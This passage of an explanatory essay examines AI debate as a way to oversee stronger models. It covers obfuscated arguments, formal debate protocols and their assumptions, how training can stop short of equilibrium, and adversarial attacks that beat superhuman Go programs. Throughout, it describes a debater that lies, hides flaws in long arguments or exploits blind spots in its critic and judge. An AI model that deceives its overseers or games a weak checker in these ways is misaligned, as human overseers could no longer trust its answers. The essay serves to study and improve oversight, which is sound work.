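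They prove that if the players have unlimited computing power, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n* to decide anything that debate can efficiently decide, where *n* is the length of the question. They also show that no judge can do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the question. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit question, but the theorem establishes only how fast the number grows. If checking the debate on a question of that length takes *n*<sup>3</sup> operations, their method needs 63 bits. Nearly all of these bits are Bob's directions to the error, so the saving depends on Bob knowing where the error is.

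### One flaw in a thousand steps

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate in 2020 with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But *Debate update* describes one tactic they had no remedy for, the obfuscated argument.

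Suppose Alice argues that a new railway signalling system can never let two trains onto the same stretch of track. Her argument has 1,000 steps, and one of them is wrong. Bob has seen the system fail in a simulation, so he knows the argument has a flaw, but every step looks reasonable to him. If he challenges a step at random, he has one chance in 1,000 of finding the flaw. Otherwise, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and Alice wins. Bob could present the simulation as a counterargument, but Alice can reply that it must contain a mistake too, although she can't say where.

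The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that a critic doubts. If the system is safe, an honest Alice might present 1,000 correct steps, and a dishonest Bob could say he is sure there's a flaw but can't find it. The judge would then hear the same two speeches as before. Checking a few steps at random hardly helps, because 99.9% of the steps in the dishonest argument are also correct. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

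Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number that quick tests show can be factored, without revealing the factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but being able to say which every time would amount to being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing, a clue that was missing from the physics debates.

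These arguments are also easy to construct. The dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and would have about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer were wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After doing this many times, the debater has probably made several false claims without knowing which ones.

Honest arguments can look much the same. An expert may be sure of an answer because of long experience, while an argument for it that a layperson can follow has many steps, nearly all of which must hold. Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest argument about icebergs, and it had more than 20 steps with only one branch followed to its end. In arguments like this, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about an individual step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

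They concluded that debate between limited players can establish only what the players could verify with their own computing power. This shrinks debate's reach from the complexity class PSPACE to MA, in which one player writes out a proof and a fast program, which may use random numbers, checks it. They expected amplification to have the same limitation. They thought an argument is trustworthy only if a random search would expose it when it is wrong, which is the case if the argument is short or stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong. Of the two main repairs since then, one requires players to write out the argument in full, and the other requires the argument to tolerate errors.

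### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a debate that an honest player can win with limited computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited power. Its simplest version goes like this:

1. Everyone agrees on a procedure for answering the question. Some of its steps call for human judgment.
2. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down all *T* steps.
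3. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
4. The judge checks that step, using the earlier steps it relies on, and ignores the rest.

Bob can find a wrong step by carrying out the same procedure and comparing his results with Alice's. Either honest player needs on the order of *T* log *T* operations, which is little more than doing the task once requires. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is. The RSA trick fails here because Alice can't just assert that there is no factor below *X*. She has to follow the agreed procedure for checking this, and either the procedure is too long for her to complete or Bob can check her work.

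The protocol therefore no longer needs unlimited honest players, but the players must be able to write out the entire argument in a form that people can judge. They must also accurately predict what a person would say about any step. The first condition rules out some of the tasks for which people might most want debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short while the version that humans can judge is too long for the system to produce. If the length of the human version were the cube of the original length, for example, 1,000 steps would become a billion.

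A second version of the protocol allows for disagreement among people. At each step that needs human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would answer yes. The players then jointly generate a random number to pick the answer the debate continues with. If Bob thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts that question to people many times. In one of the paper's examples, Alice reviews studies of caffeine and learning and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

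How close it must be depends on how quickly small errors add up. The theorem requires the procedure to be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that changing every individual probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*δ. Suppose a procedure approves a signalling system only after 1,000 yes answers in a row. If the probability of each yes drops from 100% to 99.9%, the probability of approval drops from 100% to 37%, so *K* must be more than 600.

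The number of human judgments grows as *K*<sup>2</sup> but does not grow with *T*. It may still be far too large in practice. Even for *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, after which the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce this number.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors would also keep running the debate after training, which the 2018 proposal treated as optional. No human judges take part at that stage, and users trust Alice's output only if Bob doesn't object.

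### A critic who only has to be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* doesn't require a complete written argument. It returns to splitting a claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to say where the flaw is. He only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
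2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
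5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with this subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true. Alice's last gain or loss depends on how far Bob's probability was from the person's answer.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the possible rewards grow from round to round.

Suppose Alice uses the flawed 1,000-step argument and splits it into ten groups of 100 steps, then into groups of ten, then into single steps. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He has no idea where the flaw is, so he gives each group of 100 a 90% chance of being sound. If Alice can't locate the flaw either, the group she picks will be sound nine times out of ten, so she can't gain on average by calling Bob's estimate too high or too low. At the next two levels his estimates are 99% and 99.9%, and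 they are just as accurate. Alice gets no first reward either, because her answer never matches Bob's, so Bob wins without finding the flaw.

But a dishonest Bob could give the same numbers when all 1,000 steps are correct. His last estimate would be 99.9% when the truth is 100%, so he would lose only 0.001 points. If the rewards grow by a factor of four per round, an honest Bob would have had to give Alice 1/256 of a point, or about 0.004, for her correct answer. Bob loses less by lying, so an honest Alice can't rely on this argument.

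The theorem excludes such arguments with a condition called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. When a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a single error in a random part is enough to overturn it. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most of them do, because the errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn it. ρ is a worst-case counterpart of *kL* in the recursion for distillation errors, since both limit how much errors can grow from one level to the next.

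Alice loses if she defends a true answer that has only unstable arguments. But a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable argument, so the protocol becomes less useful without rewarding false answers. The original 2025 proof contained an error because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

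The guarantee applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best reply. The proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's, adjusting his estimates until she can hardly tell them from the truth. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this construction. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists and requires limited computation, but training has to find it. The computation is limited only if *q* is small, because it includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, about a billion for ten subclaims.

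The theorem allows some error. Let *d* be the number of times that Alice splits a claim. Each player may fall short of their best possible result by less than ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> points. A share of questions no larger than ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> may lack a stable argument, or have one with subclaims that Alice can't answer. Within these limits, Alice correctly answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of all questions.

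For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three splits, the players' shortfall must be less than 0.00004 points, in a game where the last round can be worth a whole point, and at most one question in 25,600 may lack a stable argument. With ten splits, the permitted shortfall is about two billionths of a point. The theorem therefore covers approximate equilibria, but the permitted shortfall shrinks exponentially as arguments get deeper.

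### What a fragile argument costs

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) drops the requirement that Alice commit first. Alice splits a claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob then calculates the smallest ρ for which her argument would be stable if her answers were right. If that value is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random, with higher probabilities for parts that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. A person judges the last part.

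Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random will reveal a lie more than a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, she might be lying about just one, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile. In both cases Bob only has to understand how the parts support the conclusion, not which papers are sound.

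An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins. A dishonest Alice loses with a probability of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>, which is 1/64 for ρ = 4 and three splits. She could therefore win up to 98% of debates, but about 190 debates on the same question would be enough to catch her with 95% probability. With 99 parts at each split, checking everything would take nearly a million judgments. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the other does.

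The same paper proves that this number of verdicts is close to the minimum. If Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking for individual verdicts, they need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ<sup>*d*</sup> verdicts to reach the right answer with probability 1 − ε. This assumes that every step at the bottom of the argument is a separate question. The 1,000-step argument has ρ = 10 and three splits, so being right 95% of the time takes at least 900 verdicts. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't avoid this limit. Its judge needs very few verdicts only because Bob has already gone through the whole argument using his own knowledge of what people would say. A protocol could do better only by using some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

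An argument that can tolerate errors may not need a second player. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In their alternative, a single AI system proves its answer to a judge. The method works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share ε of the human judgments changed. In the most efficient version, which assumes that a dishonest system has limited computing power, the judge spot-checks on the order of 1/ε judgments. However, the computation must be specified precisely at the start, while debaters can decide how to split a claim as they go. A second player may therefore still be valuable when nobody can specify the whole procedure in advance.

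### When the judge is consistently wrong

All these protocols depend on the judge's verdict at the last step, and they define a correct answer in a way that hides part of the difficulty. In doubly-efficient debate, the correct answer is the one the agreed procedure gives when people supply the judgments. If railway engineers consistently underestimate the danger of a frozen switch motor, an answer that repeats their mistake counts as correct, and an honest Alice would have to predict the mistake and include it in her argument.

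As with voting among copies of a model, asking more people can't remove an error they all make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results could cover a judge who is wrong on a limited set of questions. The prover-estimator paper lists systematic human error among the problems that future protocols should address, and its co-author Geoffrey Irving wrote a post about such error in 2025.

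Such errors could matter greatly in prover-estimator debate because the last round carries the largest reward. In the example with ρ = 4 and three splits, a correct answer earns Alice 1/256 of a point against an honest Bob. Suppose she can steer one debate in 256 to a step where Bob's estimate is right and the judge is wrong. If the judge's error earns her a full point each time, she gains as much on average as she would by telling the truth in every debate. Bob can protect himself by learning to predict the judge's errors, but his estimates will then reflect the judge's opinions instead of the facts.

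In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey showed that even a perfectly rational judge can lead debaters away from the truth. In their simplified debates, the debaters know every fact about the world, and each argument reveals one fact. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, but has time for only a limited number of facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

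If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on no more than *N*, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. If they can reveal fewer, the error can be large. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of 11 switches are faulty, each switch has an even chance of being faulty, and each debater can reveal the state of five. After all ten revelations, the judge still doesn't know the state of the last switch, so both answers seem equally likely. The best answer for both debaters is therefore "50%", although both know the truth.

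Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that the best answers in these debates lie between the two beliefs the judge would reach under optimal argument, one for each choice of who speaks first. If the judge started with the wrong probabilities, the best answers would follow the judge's mistaken beliefs. The proof can't limit how far those beliefs could be from the truth, because that depends on the actual judge.

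The table lists the assumptions that each result removes, keeps or adds, starting with the 2018 theorem.

| Result | Removes | Keeps | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate for PSPACE, Irving and colleagues | A judge who can follow the whole argument | — | Unlimited players, perfect play, a judge who is right about the last step |
| Few judge queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | A judge who reads the whole transcript | Unlimited players, perfect play, a correct judge | Alice writes out every operation in the computation being checked |
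| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Unlimited honest players, people who always agree | A judge without systematic errors, a Bob who can find the wrong step | A complete written argument, players who can predict human verdicts, a small *K* if verdicts vary |
| Prover-estimator debate, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | A complete written argument, a Bob who can find the flaw, exact equilibrium | A correct judge | A stable argument with subclaims that Alice can answer, a commitment by Alice, a small share of wrong answers |
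| Debate with a fragility check, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* | A commitment by Alice, exceptions for some questions | A correct judge, a stable argument with subclaims that Alice can answer | On the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> repeated debates |
| Proof by a single system, Chen and colleagues | The second player | Correct answers to the judge's spot checks | A computation fixed in advance, and either tolerance for some wrong judgments or judgments with a simple algebraic structure |
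| Debate by revealing facts, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* | A judge with time for every fact | Fully informed players, perfect play | A judge who starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly, few relevant facts |

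## What happens to debate's guarantee when training stops short of equilibrium?

Training ends when the budget runs out or the scores stop improving, and either can happen well before the debaters reach the equilibrium that the theorems describe. Debaters that fall even slightly short of equilibrium could still tell many lies, and the usual training statistics don't show how far short they fall.

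Let *u*(*A*, *B*) be Alice's chance of winning, averaged over all questions, when she uses strategy *A* and Bob uses strategy *B*. A strategy covers everything a debater would say on every question. Buhl and colleagues also define equilibrium over whole policies rather than over moves in a single debate. Strategies *A* and *B* form an approximate equilibrium with shortfall δ if neither debater could raise their own chance of winning by more than δ by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed.

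Exploitability describes one debater at a time. If both sides play optimally, Alice wins with some fixed probability *v*, called the value of the game. The exploitability of her strategy is

*v* − min<sub>*B*′</sub> *u*(*A*, *B*′)

or how far below *v* the best possible opponent could push her. In an approximate equilibrium this is at most 2δ, because her current chance of winning is within δ of *v* and Bob can lower it by at most another δ.

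### Lying on one question in five

Suppose that whenever Alice lies, an honest answer to the same question would have raised her chance of winning by at least *m*. If she lies on a share *p* of questions, she could switch to honesty on just those questions and win at least *pm* more often overall. In an approximate equilibrium no change of strategy gains her more than δ, so *pm* ≤ δ, and therefore

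*p* ≤ δ/*m*

If she loses five percentage points for each lie (*m* = 0.05) and the shortfall is one percentage point (δ = 0.01), she can lie on up to 20% of questions. To lower that to 1%, training would have to reduce the shortfall to 0.05 percentage points (δ = 0.0005).

The bound depends heavily on *m*, the amount a lie lowers Alice's expected payoff against the Bob she actually faces. If Alice uses an obfuscated argument and Bob finds the flaw only once in 1,000 debates, lying lowers her expected payoff by about 0.001. The bound on *p* is then 10, which is no limit because *p* can't exceed 1.

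Bob may also have little incentive to penalize lies. Suppose Alice lies on 1% of questions and Bob never challenges her, although a challenge would raise his chance of winning those debates from 50% to 100%. Learning to challenge her would gain him only 0.005 on average, which is less than δ, so the pair can be within 0.01 of equilibrium even though Alice faces no penalty for lying.

The bound doesn't restrict which questions Alice lies about. In the earlier example, only 100 of the city's 100,000 questions were about signalling. If lying on all of them lowered her chance of winning each of those debates by 0.05, her average chance of winning would fall by 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the permitted shortfall. Measuring her overall win rate that precisely would take about 100 million debates. But a few hundred debates about signalling would be enough to detect the 0.05 drop, so a developer who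 knows which questions are dangerous can test them separately.

The remaining lies will also tend to be the ones that Bob and the judge find hardest to catch, because training most strongly discourages lies that reduce the debater's reward the most.

### Why an even score proves little

Nobody can calculate δ for a real debater, because that would mean trying every possible strategy. A developer can easily see the win rate, but when two copies of one model debate under symmetric rules, each wins half the time on average, however well or badly they argue.

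In rock-paper-scissors, two players who always choose rock tie every game, and two players who choose at random break even on average. An opponent can beat the rock players every time by choosing paper, but no opponent can gain an edge over the random players.

Comparing a model with its earlier versions doesn't solve the problem either. A model that moved from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock would beat its previous version at every step. When the two sides have different roles, as in prover-estimator debate, the balanced score may not be 50%, but a steady score still shows only that neither side is gaining on the other.

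A better test is to freeze Alice and train a new Bob only to beat her. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar test for whether Alice held back during training. If the new Bob brings her chance of winning below *v*, the difference is a lower bound on her exploitability. If he doesn't, she may be hard to exploit, or his training may have been too weak.

### Learning in circles

Training can also go on indefinitely without converging. Suppose Alice and Bob are playing rock-paper-scissors, and Alice chooses rock slightly too often. Bob gains by shifting towards paper, Alice then gains by shifting towards scissors, and Bob responds with more rock. Both learn sensibly from experience, but neither ends up choosing at random.

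Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a broad family of learning methods in which each player shifts towards the actions that would have scored best so far, with a penalty against committing to one of them too quickly. They proved that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every learning path keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started.

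Their proof relies on a quantity that stays constant during learning. When both players use multiplicative weights, a common learning method, in rock-paper-scissors, this quantity amounts to the product of their six action probabilities. At equilibrium all six are 1/3 and the product is 1/729, its highest possible value. If Alice starts by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and Bob starts by playing each action a third of the time, the product is 1/864. Because it stays at 1/864, the players can never reach equilibrium.

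The average of their past strategies does approach equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and colleagues measure each player's regret, meaning how much better that player would have done per unit of time with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Under this method, each player's regret after time *t* is at most log 3/*t*, or about 1.1/*t*. The two regrets add up to the combined exploitability of the two average strategies, so if a win scores 1 and a loss −1, that exploitability is at most 2.2/*t* points, or 0.0022 points by *t* = 1,000. But Alice's current strategy keeps returning close to her starting strategy, which loses 0.25 points per game to an opponent who always chooses paper.

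Developers normally deploy the latest version of a model. To deploy the average strategy, they would have to keep the old versions and pick one at random for each debate.

Whether debate would cycle depends on its equilibria. In the vacation example the only equilibrium is for both debaters to answer "Bali", and these learning methods converge to an equilibrium of that kind. But suppose Alice reports on the cost and safety of a transit line, and Bob has time to check only one of the two. Her scores might be:

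| | Bob checks cost | Bob checks safety |
|---|---|---|
| Alice misstates the cost | −1 | +1 |
| Alice misstates the safety | +1 | −1 |
| Alice is honest | 0 | 0 |

Alice never loses by being honest here. But if Bob checks each part half the time, lying also breaks even, so there are equilibria in which Alice mixes all three options. The theorem then applies, and if Alice starts out lying often, she will keep returning to lying about as often.

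A small change to the scores fixes this. If an undetected lie gains her only half a point (and Bob loses the same), lying loses on average against random checks. A second theorem in the same paper then implies that her share of lies shrinks to zero. So honesty has to be better than lying, not just as good, and *m* measures the margin.

These theorems assume smooth learning with exact feedback, so neural networks that learn from noisy samples may behave differently. Researchers have developed methods that damp the cycles, including one that DeepMind used for the board game Stratego. A newer Stratego system, Ataraxos, played 163 million games against itself and then beat a four-time world champion 15–1 with four draws, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). The result is impressive evidence of strength, but the champion had not trained specifically to find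 Ataraxos's weaknesses.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

The best evidence of how exploitable a very strong player can remain after self-play comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computation on one GPU.

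The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves but could not see the network's parameters. It learned only from its own moves, since copying KataGo's would have taught it to play ordinary good Go. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A rule against such passes stopped the attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against KataGo with the new rule.

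This second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Yet human amateurs could beat the adversary, because it played poorly apart from this one trick.

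KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a losing game, and the estimate often didn't drop until one move before the capture. If the two sides have equal chances under optimal play, a 97.3% loss rate means an exploitability of at least 0.47. Putting δ = 0.47 and *m* = 0.05 into the bound on lies gives 9.4, so a debater facing a Bob this exploitable could lie on every question. By comparison, the theorem for prover-estimator debate allowed a shortfall of less than 0.00004 points in the example with three splits.

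KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against a retrained version that examined just 32 positions per move. But after more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against that version when it examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. In another, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the problem. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system:

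| Defended system | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
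| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment is the closest to debate training, because each side learned from the other's improvements. Given enough search, the final KataGo reliably beat the first eight adversaries. But the separately trained adversary beat it most of the time when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, despite being trained with less than 5% as much computation. Beating every adversary it met in training was therefore weak evidence that KataGo would beat a new one.

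The defences did help. That adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and training attacks that worked against deeper search took much more computation. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

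Two news reports from 2026 show that strong Go programs can still be exploited. In July Shin Jin-seo, South Korea's top player, beat KataGo by four and a half points after nearly five hours of careful play, with a two-stone head start. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points. In August Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing foolishly, even when the program gets a nine-stone head start. His remark, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), is not a measured result, but one of Wang's co-authors had already used the ring attack to beat a KataGo program that had the same head start.

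Similar training has had partial success with language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, then tested the defender with other attack methods. The success rate of one method that writes readable prompts fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. Another method, outside the kind of attack the defence mainly targeted, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

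### When nobody is trying to exploit the system

Most KataGo users have little reason to worry about these weaknesses. The program came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weaknesses before them. People who use KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely see a huge ring of stones. A deployed debater might likewise answer questions for people who want the truth and aren't trying to trick it.

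This reply works fairly well for weaknesses in Alice. If a clever opponent can make her lose while she is telling the truth, that matters less when she answers users without a debate. The reply is weaker for Bob, because Alice can exploit his weaknesses. If a strange false argument reliably beats him, Alice does best by using it, and her reward encourages her to find it. She can then carry the habit into deployment, where Bob may not be present.

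Alice might never find such an argument. All that self-play had not corrected KataGo's weakness to rings, yet an adversary trained specifically to beat it learned to exploit the weakness with a fraction of the computation. But if neither debater explores some kind of argument, training gives them no particular reason to be honest there either. Alice may still be honest because of her earlier training, but the equilibrium argument would not explain her honesty.

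Some users will also stand to gain from a wrong answer. A construction company could search for a description of its tunnel that makes Alice overlook a fault. It might not need access to the deployed system, since Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source program and then use it on a closed one. Their adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs that it had never played before.

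### Debaters with the same blind spots

An easy way to get two equally capable debaters is to use one model for both, as Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch. This helps when Alice lies deliberately, because Bob knows what she knows and is likely to recognize the lie, even if he can't always prove it to the judge.

Shared weights don't help with mistakes that Alice makes sincerely. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a certain switch motor can't freeze. Alice states this as a fact, and Bob sees nothing to challenge. He could win by disputing it, so the pair isn't in exact equilibrium. But training can reward that challenge only if Bob sometimes tries it, and he has no reason to.

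Tseng and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in Go. A program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and get stuck in a local equilibrium, where no small change seems to help. KataGo misjudged rings, but so did its opponent, so their games did little to correct the error.

Separate training may not remove a shared blind spot. Human players have used the ring attack against several Go programs developed by different teams. The vision transformer had a different design and was trained separately, but it still lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had never played it before. All of these programs probably learned through similar self-play. A Bob from another company could therefore share Alice's mistakes, just as different language models often agree on wrong answers.

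More varied opponents might help. To find new kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues started some adversaries from an early, less specialized version, and one of these discovered the gift attack. They also recommend training against a population of players with different strategies. In debate, this could mean keeping many different Bobs and rewarding some of them for finding arguments that the others miss. If none of the Bobs knew about frozen motors, though, they would still need a source for that information.

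### Which equilibrium would training find?

Buhl and colleagues separate the claim that training has settled into a local equilibrium from the claim that this equilibrium is close to a global one, where no change of strategy, however large, would gain much. Diminishing improvement is evidence for the first claim. Their evidence for the second is much weaker. Algorithms can efficiently solve similar games that are small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large to write out this way. They acknowledge that they have no good evidence against training getting stuck at a local optimum.

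Even a global equilibrium might not be honest, and the score wouldn't show this, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same expected score. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. Under the scoring rule he proposes, honest play by both debaters is then an equilibrium. But if honest arguments also have false defeaters that convince the judge at first, the game may have many other equilibria.

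Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the outcome depends on whether the false replies run out. If they always run out before the debate ends, the honest side gets the last word, and honesty is the only equilibrium. If every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no way of scoring the judge's verdicts could make honesty the only equilibrium.

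Demski also worried that an honest equilibrium might be weak. Suppose a convincing reply takes one point from the opponent, and a successful refutation takes it back. A debater who is losing can concede and get nothing more, or lie and gain a point that the opponent will then recover. The two choices are equally good if the opponent refutes every lie. But if the opponent misses 1% of lies, each lie gains 0.01 points on average, so lying is the better choice whenever the opponent is less than perfect at refuting lies.

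To give honesty a margin, Demski proposed that a refuted debater should lose two points while the opponent still gains only one. If the opponent misses a share *r* of lies, a lie then earns

1 − 2(1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1

points on average, which is negative unless the opponent misses more than half of them. But the game is no longer zero-sum, and this creates another problem. Shah pointed out that the first debater could open with a lie and the second might concede immediately, for fear that even an honest refutation would meet another convincing lie and cost two points. Demski later accepted that he had not made much of a case for the new scoring.

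Debate might still favor honesty if training stops short of optimal play. Demski supposed that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, true or false, but that false replies to true claims would be much harder to find. Debaters of moderate ability would then learn mostly honest arguments, while perfect players would have no reason to prefer them. If he is right, training that gets closer to optimal play could make debaters less honest, and a developer would have to stop at the right point without being able to use the score to identify it.

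## Does judging get more accurate as debaters are trained?

Demski's argument doesn't settle whether better debaters will be more or less honest, so we need experiments to find out. Since 2018, researchers have measured how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate, and several have checked whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Most of their debaters only followed a prompt. Some researchers also selected the most persuasive of several arguments, and a few trained the debaters to win.

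These experiments need questions with known answers and a judge who knows less than the debaters. Some researchers hide information from the judge, such as the story that a question is about. Others show the judge everything but use a weaker model or a non-expert as the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for an answer without an opponent. In most versions, the consultant is assigned to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant gets 50% of questions right.

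### Pixels and human debaters

In the 2018 debate paper, Irving and colleagues trained a judge to recognize a handwritten digit from only six pixels of its image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two players revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit chosen in advance. Part of this gain came from the judge having to choose between only the two claimed digits instead of all ten. The players were untrained and picked pixels by searching through possible continuations, which is feasible in a game this small.

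Early tests with people found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a long text to argue for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the full text became no more accurate after reading the arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

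*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) had more success with longer and more interactive debates between people. Judges never saw the passage, only short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal. Judges were more accurate in debates between humans than in debates between less skilled AI debaters, but in consultancy they were less accurate with human consultants than with AI ones. The researchers attributed 46% of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which more skill should reduce. In human consultancy, 52% of errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skill would probably make worse. This was an early sign that accuracy in debate might rise with skill, but the study compared only two kinds of debater, which differed in many other ways.

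### Debaters that only follow a prompt

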